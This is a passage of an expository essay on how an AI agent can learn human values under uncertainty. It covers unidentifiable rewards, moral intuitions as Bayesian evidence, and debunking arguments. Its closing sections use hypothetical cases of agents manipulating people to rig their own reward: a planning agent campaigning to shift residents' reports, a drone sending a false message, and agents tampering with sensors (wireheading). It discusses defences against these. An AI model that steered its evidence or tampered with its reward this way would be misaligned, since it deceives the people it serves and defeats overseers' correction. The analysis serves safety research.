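| Homes | Picks what she values most | Housing |
| Nature | Picks what she values least | Housing |
| Nothing | Votes for housing whatever her values are | Housing |
| Voting for housing, for its own sake | Picks what is most rewarding right now | Housing |

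The theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof pairs whatever values we assign to Ruth with a planner that ignores them and always produces the behaviour she actually shows.

More observation can't help, because the agent already knows everything she would do. The agent could still do great harm. Mindermann and Armstrong use an earlier result to show that, whatever policy the agent follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

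Scientists face a similar problem when many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. The surprising part of the paper is that this doesn't work here. The argument measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together, and it has three steps:

1. Take the shortest description of any pair that fits Ruth's behaviour. A short extra instruction, "apply this planner to these values", turns it into a description of her behaviour.
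2. Another short instruction turns her behaviour into one of the odd accounts in the table, such as "she values nothing and simply acts this way". That account is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest one that fits. Even if the shortest way to predict Ruth is to describe her real values and reasoning, the odd account can use that description and then discard the values.
3. Take any sensible account of Ruth, reverse her values, and replace her planner with one that does the opposite of what it would have done. Two minus signs are enough, so the reversed account is about as long as the sensible one.

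Simplicity therefore can't reliably separate what Ruth wants from the exact opposite. Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the sensible account is much longer than the odd ones, so a simplicity prior would favor the odd ones. They point out that people have hundreds of biases of particular sizes. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of a person has to specify the size of each such error, which isn't necessary in an account that treats nothing as an error, such as "she simply acts this way".

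Their result is slightly weaker than it sounds, because "about as long" allows a difference of a few bits. If the two minus signs took 10 bits, the sensible account would start out about 1,000 times as probable as its opposite. But a language in which "pick the worst" was the shorter instruction would reverse that advantage, and no behaviour could correct it, so a designer shouldn't let so much depend on the choice of programming language.

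### Assumptions about how people choose

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the designer has to add normative assumptions, which are claims about a person's values or her planner that can't be deduced from observing her. The noisy-choice formula with a positive parameter makes one such assumption, that people tend to choose what they value. Mindermann and Armstrong call it too strong because people's mistakes are often systematic.

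We can see the effect of such an assumption by making the agent unsure of it. Suppose Ruth's parameter is either 2 or −2, with probabilities that don't depend on what she values. If both are equally probable, her votes never change the odds between A and B. If 2 has a probability of 0.9, her first vote for housing raises the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.80, and further votes move it toward 0.9 but never above it, because they can't remove the agent's doubt about her planner.

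All learning from experience needs assumptions. We can't prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, for example, without assuming that the future resembles the past. But someone who bets against the sunrise soon loses money, whereas an agent that has Ruth's values backwards gets no sign of its mistake, because it predicts her votes as well as an agent that has them right.

People judge one another's values and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong accept this and infer that people share assumptions beyond simplicity. If so, the designer could try to write those assumptions down or learn them from people's judgements. For example, she could assume that people who regret a choice as soon as they hear the facts probably made a mistake. But people's judgements can differ and change. The paper cites research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently,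 and an experiment in which some people changed their minds about whether a choice was rational after hearing an argument.

Another approach is to study people on tasks where their values are already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes research that uses such tasks to learn how people turn values into behaviour. One project estimated drivers' skill by assuming that they didn't want to hit obstacles. The town could pay residents to find the cheapest bus route, measure how often they succeed, and use the result to interpret their votes. This is probably the best practical answer to the theorem, but it still assumes that residents wanted the money and that they make similar mistakes about bus routes and land. Someone who is good at comparing fares may still struggle to imagine what it is like to live next to a building site.

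The designer can also list a few plausible kinds of mistake and estimate them together with the values. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models playing games over several rounds. It puts one prior on each model's preferences and another on features of its decision-making, such as how much it discounts later rounds, and updates both on the model's moves. The estimates of the preferences then reflect uncertainty about the mistakes. This is much better than assuming a single planner, but it avoids the theorem only by excluding most planners. If someone makes a mistake that isn't on the list, the agent may interpret it as a preference.

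The theorem is about behaviour, so a brain scan might provide evidence that it doesn't cover. If Ruth's brain holds an estimate of how much reward each situation will bring, as Sotala's definition of values supposes, a scan could in principle distinguish "she loves nature and votes perversely" from "she loves homes". Someone would still have to assume that this part of the brain represents her values rather than, say, a craving she would like to lose, but that assumption seems far more secure than one about programming languages.

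### What stays open when the planner is known

Even if Ruth follows the noisy-choice formula exactly and the agent knows her parameter, her behaviour over time doesn't fix her reward function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem, which goes back to 2002, that identifies what is left open. Let Φ be any function that gives each state *s* a number, let *s′* be the next state, and let δ be the factor by which Ruth discounts each later step. The reward functions

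$$r(s,a) \quad\text{and}\quad r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \delta\, E[\Phi(s')]$$

lead to exactly the same behaviour, however much of it the agent observes.

Suppose δ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 when Ruth is in the park and 0 elsewhere. The altered function adds 10 to her reward on each day she is in the park and subtracts 9 on the day before. A reward of 10 is worth 9 a day earlier, so the two cancel and she goes to the park as often as she would under the original function. Now suppose the town starts locking the gate at random on half of all days. If the altered function still subtracts 9 when she sets out, the reward that follows is worth only 4.5 on average, so the function discourages walks that the original one doesn't. Two reward functions that rank her options identically in the old town can therefore rank them differently in the new one. This matters for an agent that plans towns, because it will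 keep changing what is possible.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing the option with the highest worst-case value across all the reward functions that fit the feedback. If both A and B fit, the agent builds the mixed site, which is worth at least 0.6, while the park and the housing could each be worth 0. If C fits as well, the mixed site's worst case falls to 0.1, but the agent still builds it because the worst case for the other two is 0. Averaging the same three candidates with equal probability favoured the park.

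The worst-case rule is useful when a few reward functions remain and the designer has no idea how probable each one is. It can't help her choose between plans if she takes the theorem about planners literally and lets every function from 0 to 1 remain, just as assuming the worst didn't help with "none of the above". Averaging still lets her choose, but the relative weights of functions that predict the same behaviour come entirely from the prior. If Ruth's votes can't distinguish two accounts of her values, the designer should look for different evidence, such as asking Ruth why she voted as she did, before collecting more votes.

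## Using moral intuitions and arguments as evidence

Ruth's votes and feelings are evidence about what she wants, but if the target is a moral truth, she and everyone else in the town could want the wrong thing. Philosophers who argue about what really matters rely mostly on moral intuitions (judgements that seem right before anyone has argued for them) and on arguments that connect them. The agent can use both as evidence if the designer can estimate how probable each intuition or argument would be under each candidate utility function.

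### Fitting theories to intuitions

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, treats moral philosophy as a curve-fitting problem. If a scientist's measurements contain errors, a curve that passes through every point fits the errors too and predicts new points badly. A straight line that misses most of the points slightly often does better. In moral philosophy, intuitions are the data points and moral theories are the curves, and the philosopher also needs hypotheses about what makes intuitions go wrong. Beckstead thinks Bayes' rule should literally govern how much we believe a moral theory.

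Suppose the town once promised a donor, now dead, that it would keep the plot open. On a simple theory, only people's wellbeing matters, so the town may break the promise if homes would do more good. A rival theory adds that promises matter even when keeping them benefits nobody. The designer favours simplicity, so she gives the simple theory a probability of 0.8 and the rival 0.2. Then she thinks about the donor and has a strong intuition that breaking the promise would be wrong. The effect depends on how often such intuitions favour the right theory:

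| Intuitions in favour of the rival | Probability of the simple theory |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| One, from a source that is right 90 percent of the time | 0.31 |
| One, from a source that is right 60 percent of the time | 0.73 |
| Ten independent ones, each right 60 percent of the time | 0.06 |
| Ten that all come from one source, right 60 percent of the time | 0.73 |

The less reliable the intuitions, the more the answer depends on the prior. A theory can't be more probable than its least plausible implication, as some philosophers object, but the implication's probability also depends on the rest of the evidence. An intuition that is right 60 percent of the time therefore doesn't limit the simple theory's probability to 0.4. In the third row, the theory still has a probability of 0.73, and the chance that the intuition is correct falls to 0.27.

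Beckstead explains the last two rows by comparing two compasses. The first is often wrong, but its errors are independent, so averaging enough readings will show where north is. The second is set to point roughly where the first pointed on one occasion. Averaging a thousand of its readings gives a very precise estimate of that direction, which may not be north.

The designer could imagine ten different donors and have the same intuition about each. But if she has it only because she pictures a donor who finds out and is hurt, the ten intuitions count as one. Even a 1 percent chance that they share a source leaves the simple theory with a probability of 0.58, instead of the 0.06 it would have if they were certainly independent. This is because ten independent intuitions that are each right only 60 percent of the time would rarely all agree, so their agreement is a sign of a common source.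 Three intuitions with unrelated sources would lower the theory's probability to 0.54, more than ten from a single source would.

Beckstead therefore thinks that philosophers reject theories too readily over one kind of counterexample, but he allows exceptions, such as a counterexample to average utilitarianism. That theory ranks outcomes by people's average wellbeing, so it implies that a hell improves if we add more people who suffer slightly less than those already there. People who liked the theory were thinking of good lives and had never considered such a case, and nearly everyone is sure that adding miserable people makes things worse. He thinks a counterexample like that can be enough to reject a theory.

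### How often intuitions are wrong

Beckstead argues that moral errors are common and tend to share causes. People once confidently accepted slavery and the subjection of women. Even great philosophers made such mistakes, as when Aristotle defended slavery. These people felt as sure as we do, so he concludes that we are probably making serious mistakes too. Beckstead doubts that knowing the facts we have now would have been enough to correct them, because psychological research suggests that people often reach moral verdicts unconsciously and find reasons afterwards, so they can replace any reason that is disproved.

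Psychologists have also found errors in present-day moral intuitions. In one experiment, people would pay about as much to spare 9,000 people a kidney stone as to spare 90,000. In another, participants preferred saving 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 to saving 4,500 in a camp of 250,000. Professional philosophers' judgements about moral cases depend on the order in which they read the cases, just as other people's do.

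The last body of evidence consists of proofs that some very convincing judgements contradict one another. The philosopher Larry Temkin describes a series of cases. In the first, two people receive electric shocks for nine years. Each later case has twice as many people and lasts nine tenths as long. By the two-hundredth, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ people each receive a shock lasting about a fifth of a second. Every step seems to make things worse, yet the last case seems better than the first. These judgements can't both be true if "worse than" is transitive, and it seems obvious that it is. When three claims can't all be true, their probabilities can add up to at most 2. A philosopher who gives 0.9 to each has to lower the total by at least 0.7, but the proof doesn't determine how to divide that reduction among the claims.

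One objection is that nobody can measure the error rate without knowing the moral truth. We have no better standard to check our moral judgements against, so we rely on those same judgements when we count slavery as a past error. Someone who thinks proportions matter morally would deny that the refugee experiment found any error. Beckstead accepts that calling something a bias is partly a moral claim. He also thinks moral biases are harder to detect than other kinds, and concludes that many remain undiscovered.

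The objection is only partly right, because disagreement sets a minimum error rate even if nobody knows the answers. In the 1950 poll about journalists, support for admitting communist reporters was 36 or 73 percent, depending on the order of the questions, for an average of 54.5 percent. Suppose the question has one right answer and everyone who didn't say yes said no. Then 54.5 percent of the answers were right if the right answer is yes, and 45.5 percent if it is no. The designer can therefore rule out a reliability of 90 percent for this question, but she can't tell whether people did slightly better or worse than a coin toss. She learns much less when people agree, because they may all be wrong in the same way. The poll is also little help in judging how reliable people are on simpler questions, such as whether torture for fun is wrong.

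### Where an intuition came from

A debunking argument tries to weaken a moral belief by explaining how people came to hold it. Ruth's love of open landscapes, from the earlier example, could be challenged in a similar way, since she may have it only because her distant ancestors found food and water in them. In *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics*, Yeo works out how much such an explanation should change someone's confidence in the belief.

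Suppose the designer starts with even odds between candidates A (nature) and B (homes). She has an intuition that nature matters more, and believes that she would have it with probability 0.9 if A is right and 0.1 if B is right. That raises A to 0.9. Then she learns the story about her ancestors. It doesn't change her prior, but it may change either of the other two figures. With Yeo's numbers, the results are:

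| What the story shows | Chance of the intuition if A is right | Chance of the intuition if B is right | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No story) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| She could easily have lacked the intuition even if A is right | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| She could easily have had it even if B is right | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Both middle rows change one figure by 0.4, but the second lowers the probability of A more. Yeo proves that this kind of change always has the larger effect if the intuition initially favoured the hypothesis. At 0.64 the agent still just prefers the park to the mixed site, because the threshold is 7/11. At 0.50 it builds the mixed site. Even then, the story has only returned A to its prior, because showing that an intuition in favour of A is worthless as evidence gives no reason to think A is false.

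People who never relied on the intuition have no adjustment to make after hearing the story, and someone who had given it too little weight could even become more confident. This matters for a designer who took her prior from a survey of philosophers or from a language model. Human intuitions have already shaped that prior, and she doesn't know by how much, so she can't work out how much to subtract. It is better to leave intuitions out of the prior where possible and enter them as evidence, so that she can revise their weight later.

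Defenders of an intuition can reply that its origin counts in its favour. Evolution tends to produce beliefs that help us survive, and survival is usually good, so evolved moral beliefs may be right more often than chance. In Yeo's model, the evolutionary story itself would then raise the probability of the hypothesis. If it raised A from 0.5 to 0.6 before the intuition was counted, the 0.64 in the table would become 0.73. But the reply depends on the belief that survival is good, which evolution would also have given us.

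Two debunking explanations of the same intuition may not justify discounting it twice. If psychologists show that an intuition depends on how a question is worded, we already know how reliable it is. Learning that natural selection made our minds sensitive to wording would then give the designer no further reason to discount it.

### When the agent meets a debunking argument

A capable agent will come across these arguments by itself. Dale and Saad point out that the arguments could matter even if the target is what people want. Ruth may want her values to take account of where they came from. An agent that ignored the origin of her love of landscapes would then fail her by her own standard.

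According to the most ambitious debunking argument, evolution shaped all our values without regard to moral truth. Dale and Saad observe that we would then have no obvious way to correct our values, since choosing a better standard would take another value judgement. A Bayesian agent that accepted the argument would treat each intuition as equally probable whichever candidate utility function was correct, and so would return to its prior. It could still act, but it would depend entirely on a prior that a person with evolved values had chosen.

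With arguments that have a narrower target, the risk is that an agent will apply them too broadly. It might correctly learn that tribal instincts explain people's contempt for animals, and then conclude that the importance of friends and family is an illusion for the same reason. Hiding the arguments probably wouldn't help, because their premises are scattered throughout the text that AI systems learn from, and an agent that noticed the arguments were missing might take that as a sign that they were good.

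Dale and Saad therefore recommend building AI systems that err toward changing their values too little in response to debunking arguments, and that let overseers correct them later. Responding badly to one argument could make a safe system dangerous, and responding well wouldn't be enough to fix a dangerous one. I find this convincing for an agent whose starting values are tolerable, but if those values are doing serious harm, caution about changing them prolongs the harm.

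They also propose a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. To test one, they suggest giving three copies of GPT-4 made-up evidence that our belief in the badness of early death is an evolutionary accident. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, and a single vote against would prevent the killing. If each copy independently had a one in ten chance of being fooled, all three would be fooled one time in a thousand. But copies of one model probably share weaknesses, so the true figure could be close to one in ten. The second compass has the same defect. Dale and Saad suggest that members could also differ in design and training data, which should help more than giving one model three roles. They accept that a parliament suits only situations where doing nothing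 is fairly safe, which excludes driving on a motorway.

### How an argument can be evidence

People and computers can learn from an argument even when they already knew all its premises, because they haven't worked out everything their beliefs imply. Bayes' rule in its standard form doesn't cover this kind of learning, because it applies to an agent that has already worked out all those implications.

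Beckstead compares using moral intuitions as evidence to a case in mathematics. Someone wonders whether every differentiable function (one with a definite slope at each point) is continuous (has no jumps), but can't find a proof, so she checks many functions by a method that sometimes fails. Each result is reasonable evidence, even though the answer follows from logic alone. He acknowledges that nobody has a fully satisfactory theory of such reasoning, but it seems no more mysterious in ethics than in mathematics.

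An argument can show that a person's probabilities are inconsistent. Suppose the designer assigns probability 0.9 to "the town should meet its most urgent need", 0.9 to "housing is its most urgent need" and only 0.3 to "the town should build housing". A resident points out that the first two claims imply the third. The third must then have a probability of at least 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. The designer can raise it to 0.8, or keep it at 0.3 and lower one of the premises to 0.4. The argument shows that she must change at least one of the three probabilities, but not which one.

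The appearance of a good argument is also evidence, to the extent that it is more likely if one candidate is right than if another is. Suppose a month of open discussion would produce a persuasive case for housing with probability 0.6 if B is right and 0.3 if A is right. Hearing such a case then raises the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.67. But an excellent lawyer hired by a building firm would produce a persuasive case whichever candidate was right, so hearing it should change nothing. The agent therefore needs to know who was looking for arguments and on which side, as well as how convincing the arguments are.

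Vallinder (2018), in *Bayesian Variations*, describes other observations that can bear on moral questions in the same way:

- **Testimony.** If a thoughtful person says that an act is wrong, that is evidence for anyone who thinks she would be more likely to say so if it were.
- **Guilt.** A person who feels unexpectedly guilty has some evidence that she did wrong, provided that she thinks guilt tracks wrongdoing. If she knew beforehand that she would feel guilty, the feeling tells her nothing new.
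- **Track record.** Jeremy Bentham, an early utilitarian, used his theory to argue for women's equality, the decriminalisation of homosexuality and the protection of animals. Immanuel Kant's views on women and homosexuality now look terrible. If today's opinion is right on these points, utilitarianism has made some good predictions.

Utilitarianism's track record is the weakest of these, as Vallinder partly accepts. Bentham may have been more willing than Kant to ignore the opinions of his time. Utilitarianism also has implications that most people still reject, and any theory would look good if we judged it only by the cases where it did well.

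### Theories nobody had thought of

An argument sometimes introduces a possibility that had not been assigned any probability. Vallinder uses Judith Jarvis Thomson's story of someone who wakes up connected to a famous violinist, who will die unless they stay connected for nine months. A person who has never heard the story hasn't considered whether she would have to stay, which is different from being undecided. Vallinder calls the change that hearing it brings awareness growth, which can add a new possibility or divide an old one more finely. New moral theories raise the same difficulty for a prior, since Bayes' rule can only move probability among the candidates the prior already includes.

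One proposal, called reverse Bayesianism, is to keep the ratios between the old candidates' probabilities. If A and B are at even odds and the designer gives a new candidate 0.2, A and B each fall to 0.4. The rule doesn't determine the 0.2. Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson also think that the ratios should sometimes change. In their example, someone sees her partner, who had claimed to be working late, enter her best friend's house, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Then another friend suggests that they might be planning a surprise party. This makes an affair seem much less likely relative to the possibility that her partner is simply overworked.

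The same thing can happen to the town's prior. Suppose residents petition to keep the low ground open, and the designer gives this a probability of 0.8 if A is right and 0.1 if B is right. The probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.89, and the agent plans a park. Then somebody mentions floods, and the designer realises that people who care most about homes might also want the low ground open, to keep their homes dry. She raises the 0.1 to 0.6, so A falls to 0.57 and the agent plans the mixed site. She has received no new evidence, and a rule that preserved the old ratio would have kept A at 0.89.

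Vallinder concludes that rationality constrains these changes only weakly. Two people can start with the same probabilities, learn of the same new theory and reasonably end up with very different probabilities. But the designer of an automatic agent has to give it a rule. She could take the new theory's probability from a share reserved for "none of the above", although some philosophers object to giving a number to possibilities one can't describe. A simplicity prior would set the theory's probability by the length of its description, and she could at least fix that rule before knowing whether she likes the theory.

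Awareness growth is central to Vallinder's account of reflective equilibrium. A person starts with judgements about cases, thinks of a principle that might explain them, and tests it on new cases. At first the new principle leaves her confidence in the judgements unchanged, since it is meant to explain them. Later she may revise the judgements because of the principle. She has reached equilibrium when her probabilities cover both principles and cases and obey the rules of probability.

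This is a low standard. Vallinder notes that someone evenly divided between ten very different theories could meet it, and suggests also requiring that one theory have a high and stable probability. The formal account also doesn't exclude bizarre principles, such as one that permits murder on every fifth day of the month, so it is up to the person to find them implausible.

He also argues that judgements which survive many rounds of revision are unlikely to be noise, so a good theory should explain all of them. This argument works for random errors, but a bias that affects every relevant case in the same direction would also survive revision, and the theory would then fit the bias. The designer should therefore still ask where a judgement came from, however long someone has held it.

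### Refining values before acting

People can also learn more about the values they already hold. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* models this in Jeffrey and Bolker's decision theory, where an option is worth the average of its more specific versions. To refine an option is to split it into versions that the agent hadn't distinguished before. If *U*₀ is the agent's utility now and *U*₁ is its utility after thinking, the main assumption is

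$$U_0(\text{option}) = E[U_1(\text{option})]$$

Under this reflection principle, the agent's present valuation equals the average of the valuations it expects to reach, so it may expect to change its mind but can't predict in which direction.

For example, at even odds the agent values the mixed site at 0.65 without having thought about where on the plot the homes would go. It expects one of two layouts to be worth 0.75 and the other 0.55, but doesn't know which. If it acts now, it gets a random layout, worth 0.65 on average, whereas thinking first lets it pick the one worth 0.75. Thinking is therefore worthwhile if it uses up less than 0.1 in value. The theorem generalises this to any case where the agent is uncertain how its best option will look after refinement. The expected value of refining that option is then strictly positive, before subtracting any value lost by thinking.

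The proof is hard to fault, because the gain comes from replacing an average with a choice, but the reflection principle is easier to doubt. Suppose an agent expects a skilled salesman to make every plan with housing look better than it is. The agent can predict which way its values will move, so it should not treat its later opinion as an improvement, and the theorem gives it no reason to listen to him. The theorem also requires probabilities for the possible results, and someone who has never thought of a theory may have no idea what she would conclude about it.

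*Learning the Value of Value Learning* also considers conflicts between people. In one example, a tree grower and a baker find a rare orange and at first see only a fixed prize to divide or fight over. After some thought, they realise that the grower wants the seeds and the baker wants the peel, so both can have nearly everything they want. The paper proves that refinement will typically turn such conflicts into situations where both sides can gain. In this example, though, the grower presumably wanted the seeds all along, and the two discovered a better way to describe their options. It is less clear that the result covers people who come to value something new.

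Even so, the designer can use it. A and B disagree much as the grower and the baker did. Suppose the agent works out a layout, with homes along the road and a meadow by the river, that is worth 0.8 under both candidates. The original mixed site was the best plan only if A's probability was between 1/3 and 7/11. The new layout is best if that probability is between 0.2 and 0.8, so many people who disagree about the prior could agree to build it.

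## Keeping the agent from steering its own evidence

An agent that learns from people can also influence them. It might word a survey to favour homes, choose which residents to ask, or avoid asking at all. Dewey mentions this danger in a footnote and points out that an agent whose probabilities obey the axioms can't deliberately raise the probability of any candidate. This holds only under an assumption that a designer can easily break.

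### Why a consistent agent can't push its probabilities

Before the residents' survey, candidate A (nature) has a probability of 0.5. Afterwards it has 0.75 or 0.25, and the two results are equally likely, so the average is still 0.5. For any action *a* and possible observations *o*:

$$\sum_o P(o \mid a)\,P(U \mid o, a) = \sum_o P(U \text{ and } o \mid a) = P(U \mid a) = P(U)$$

The first step is the definition of conditional probability, and the second adds up all the ways *U* could be right. The last step assumes that the action neither changes which candidate is right nor reveals anything about it. This result, called conservation of expected evidence, is the counterpart for probabilities of the previous section's reflection principle for valuations.

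Suppose the agent words the survey so that it favours homes with probability 0.95 if B (homes) is right and 0.85 if A (nature) is right. The agent knows how it worded the questions, so a result for homes raises its probability for B only to 0.53. The rarer result for nature still raises its probability for A to 0.75, and the average probability for each, weighted by how likely each result is, is again 0.5. The slanted survey is worth 0.66 to the agent and the honest one 0.75, so the agent has a reason to ask honestly.

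This protection disappears if the designer gives the agent a fixed table of likelihoods that ignores the wording. The agent would then expect a result for homes nine times in ten, but would treat either result as if it came from the honest survey. On average it would give B a probability of 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7 after the survey. Because its forecasts contradict its rule for learning, the agent can shift its own expected belief by choosing the wording.

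### When the agent's actions change the answer

The last step of the proof also fails if the designer defines the right function as whatever residents report next year, which is tempting because it is easy to check. Suppose the soil is poor, so that even the best park is worth only 0.8 under A, while housing is worth 1 under B. If the agent leaves the residents alone, they are equally likely to report either candidate, and the agent can expect 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9. If it runs a campaign that guarantees they report B, it can expect 1.

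The agent will therefore run the campaign if doing so lowers utility by less than 0.1. Its reasoning is correct, because by the designer's definition the campaign makes B right. A trial on good soil, where both candidates reach 1, wouldn't have revealed the flaw, because the agent would have had nothing to gain from the campaign.

The sandwich drone from the first section could go wrong in the same way. If the right destination is wherever the customer was when he ordered, the drone can learn that location but can't change it. But if the right destination is wherever he is at noon, and his home is closer than his office, the drone could shorten its trip by sending him home with a false message about a burst pipe.

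### Armstrong's conditions

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, calls this kind of manipulation motivated value selection. In his example, an agent assigns equal probability to two utility functions, one that counts cakes baked and one that counts people killed. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which utility function is right.

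If the agent judged its later actions by its present probabilities, it would see no point in asking, like the drone that wouldn't give anything up to find its customer. Dewey's formula avoids that error, because it makes asking worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, while causing three deaths without asking is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

But now suppose the agent has worked out that the programmer would answer "cake", yet keeps its probabilities at 50-50 until it hears the answer. Asking is then worth 1, because it leads to one cake. Not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent chooses not to ask. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would give up some utility to hear the answer.

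To rule this out, Armstrong requires that no action change the expected probability of any candidate utility function, a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics. Under this condition, an agent that knows what it will be told about values must already believe it.

That isn't quite enough. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, and will learn which is easier before it acts. It expects 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A reliable source then offers to tell it whether the right option is the easy one or the hard one, and the agent foresees that the answer will be "the hard one". Hearing this would reduce its expected utility to 1, so it refuses to listen. Yet cakes and deaths each keep an expected probability of one half whether it listens or not. Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition so that it holds given any fact *h*:

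$$E[P(U \mid h, a)] = P(U \mid h)$$

The agent must already believe that if deaths are easy, cakes are right, so it gains nothing by refusing to listen. An agent that meets this condition and judges its future actions by the probabilities it will hold at that time seeks information about values only to make better decisions.

Armstrong didn't know how to build such an agent in general, and he thought the condition might be too strong. He also proposed an alternative without a prior over utility functions. The agent follows one function at a time, and when its overseers change the function, a correction cancels whatever it would gain or lose. If it expects 0.8 from pursuing A and would expect 1 from pursuing B, switching to B comes with a deduction of 0.2. It then has no reason to cause or prevent the switch. But it also has no reason to protect the equipment that makes switching possible,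 and it would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain now.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two standards for an agent that learns its reward function while acting on it:

- **Uninfluenceable.** Facts about the environment determine how probable each reward function is, and the agent only learns those facts. If *μ* is a possible environment and *h* a complete history, then P(*R* | *h*) is the sum over all *μ* of P(*R* | *μ*) × P(*μ* | *h*).
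- **Unriggable.** The average reward function the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever policy it follows. If some policy changes that average, the process is riggable.

Their example is a child who will adopt whichever career the first parent she asks recommends. Banking would bring her a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. The same rule can meet either standard or neither, depending on what she believes about her parents.

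If a daughter knows that her parents agree on which career she should have, but not which one it is, her learning process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact. If she knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", the process is riggable, because she can pick her career by picking whom to ask. She would then ask her mother even if doing so lost her 1 point in either career, since she would get 10 − 1 = 9 points as a banker and only 1 as a doctor. Asking her mother lowers her score under both reward functions, but it also determines which of them applies. The paper proves that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a sure loss of this kind.

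Now suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The process is unriggable, since she has an even chance of each career whichever parent she asks, but it isn't uninfluenceable. Suppose her mother would say "banker" and her father "doctor". She would become certain of banking if she asked her mother and of medicine if she asked her father. For the process to be uninfluenceable, both answers would have to be right in this same case, and no fact about the world could make both true.

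Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds only in a weaker sense. For any unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of environments leads to the same best behaviour, though its reward functions may look strange. For the child with independent parents, if both parents would say "banker", the equivalent process gives banking a weight of 1.5 and medicine −0.5.

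An unriggable process can still let an agent swap its goal for an easier one. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. "White should win" has a probability of one half either way, so the process is unriggable, but the agent reverses the reward because losing on purpose is easier. Armstrong's stronger condition forbids this because, given the result of the toss, the reversal changes that probability from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1.

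Armstrong and colleagues make any learning process uninfluenceable by having it depend on something the agent can't affect. An agent told to pursue the goal that someone sealed in an envelope an hour ago can only find out what that goal is, but an agent told to pursue whatever goal the envelope holds in an hour can write its own. We can fix this by telling the agent to pursue the goal that the envelope would have held in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still tamper with the envelope, but it learns nothing about its goal by doing so.

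The researchers tested this in a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1. The standard agent adopted the answer of the first parent it asked and stayed evenly split if it asked neither. The counterfactual agent pursued whatever the mother would say if asked, and the researchers scored both agents by her hypothetical answer.

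| What the agent knows beforehand | What the standard agent does | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is a coin toss | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the town, the target could be what residents would have reported next year if the agent had never existed. The agent then gains nothing by campaigning for homes, because it knows that it caused the resulting reports. But it has to estimate opinions in a world nobody will observe, and if residents would never have heard about the flood risk without the agent, those opinions would not take the risk into account. The fix also conflicts with keeping the agent correctable. Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost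 any learning process people can modify while it runs will be riggable, so an uninfluenceable process requires the designer to get much more right in advance.

### Rewards as evidence

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) addresses the problem of an agent whose forecasts contradict its rule for learning. Wireheading means tampering with the source of one's reward instead of earning it. In the paper's design, a judge looks at the state of the world and gives a reward equal to that state's true utility. The agent treats the reward it receives as evidence about the judge's utility function, but it can also tamper with its sensor.

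This alone doesn't remove the incentive. Suppose a chess agent assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function that scores a loss at −1, and 1/3 to one that scores a loss at 1. Both score avoiding a loss at 0. The agent can lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only the second function fits that report, so the agent becomes certain of that function and values the loss at 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that without a further restriction, such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward-seeker would.

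The restriction compares the agent's forecast of what its sensor will show with a forecast of what an honest judge would report, averaged over the candidates. The agent may take an action only if the two forecasts match in every state that might follow. If it rigs its sensor to show 1, it expects a 1 with certainty, but an honest judge would report a 1 with probability only 1/3, so the restriction forbids the action. For permitted actions, the expected posterior equals the prior, and losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent tries not to lose.

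The same check would catch the slanted survey, because the agent expects a result for homes with probability 0.9, but its fixed table implies 0.5. The designer doesn't have to list every kind of manipulation in advance, which is the best feature of the proposal.

In a toy simulation with 20 states and ten utility functions, the ordinary reward-seeker always chose a state in which its sensor showed the maximum, while the restricted agent chose only among permitted actions. However, the theorem covers only an agent that acts once and receives one reward. It also assumes that the two forecasts agree whenever the sensor works properly. To ensure this, the designer needs some situations in which she is sure the sensor is working properly. The result removes only the incentive to tamper, so the agent could still damage its sensor by accident.

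### Treating one's own choices as evidence

The forum post *how to model uncertainty about preferences*, by quetzal_rainbow, describes an agent that becomes certain of its values for no good reason. The agent knows that it maximises expected utility but is unsure which of two utility functions it has. It takes the action that looks best on average across the two, which is also the best action under one of them. It then reasons that an agent with that function would have acted this way, and becomes certain that the function is its own.

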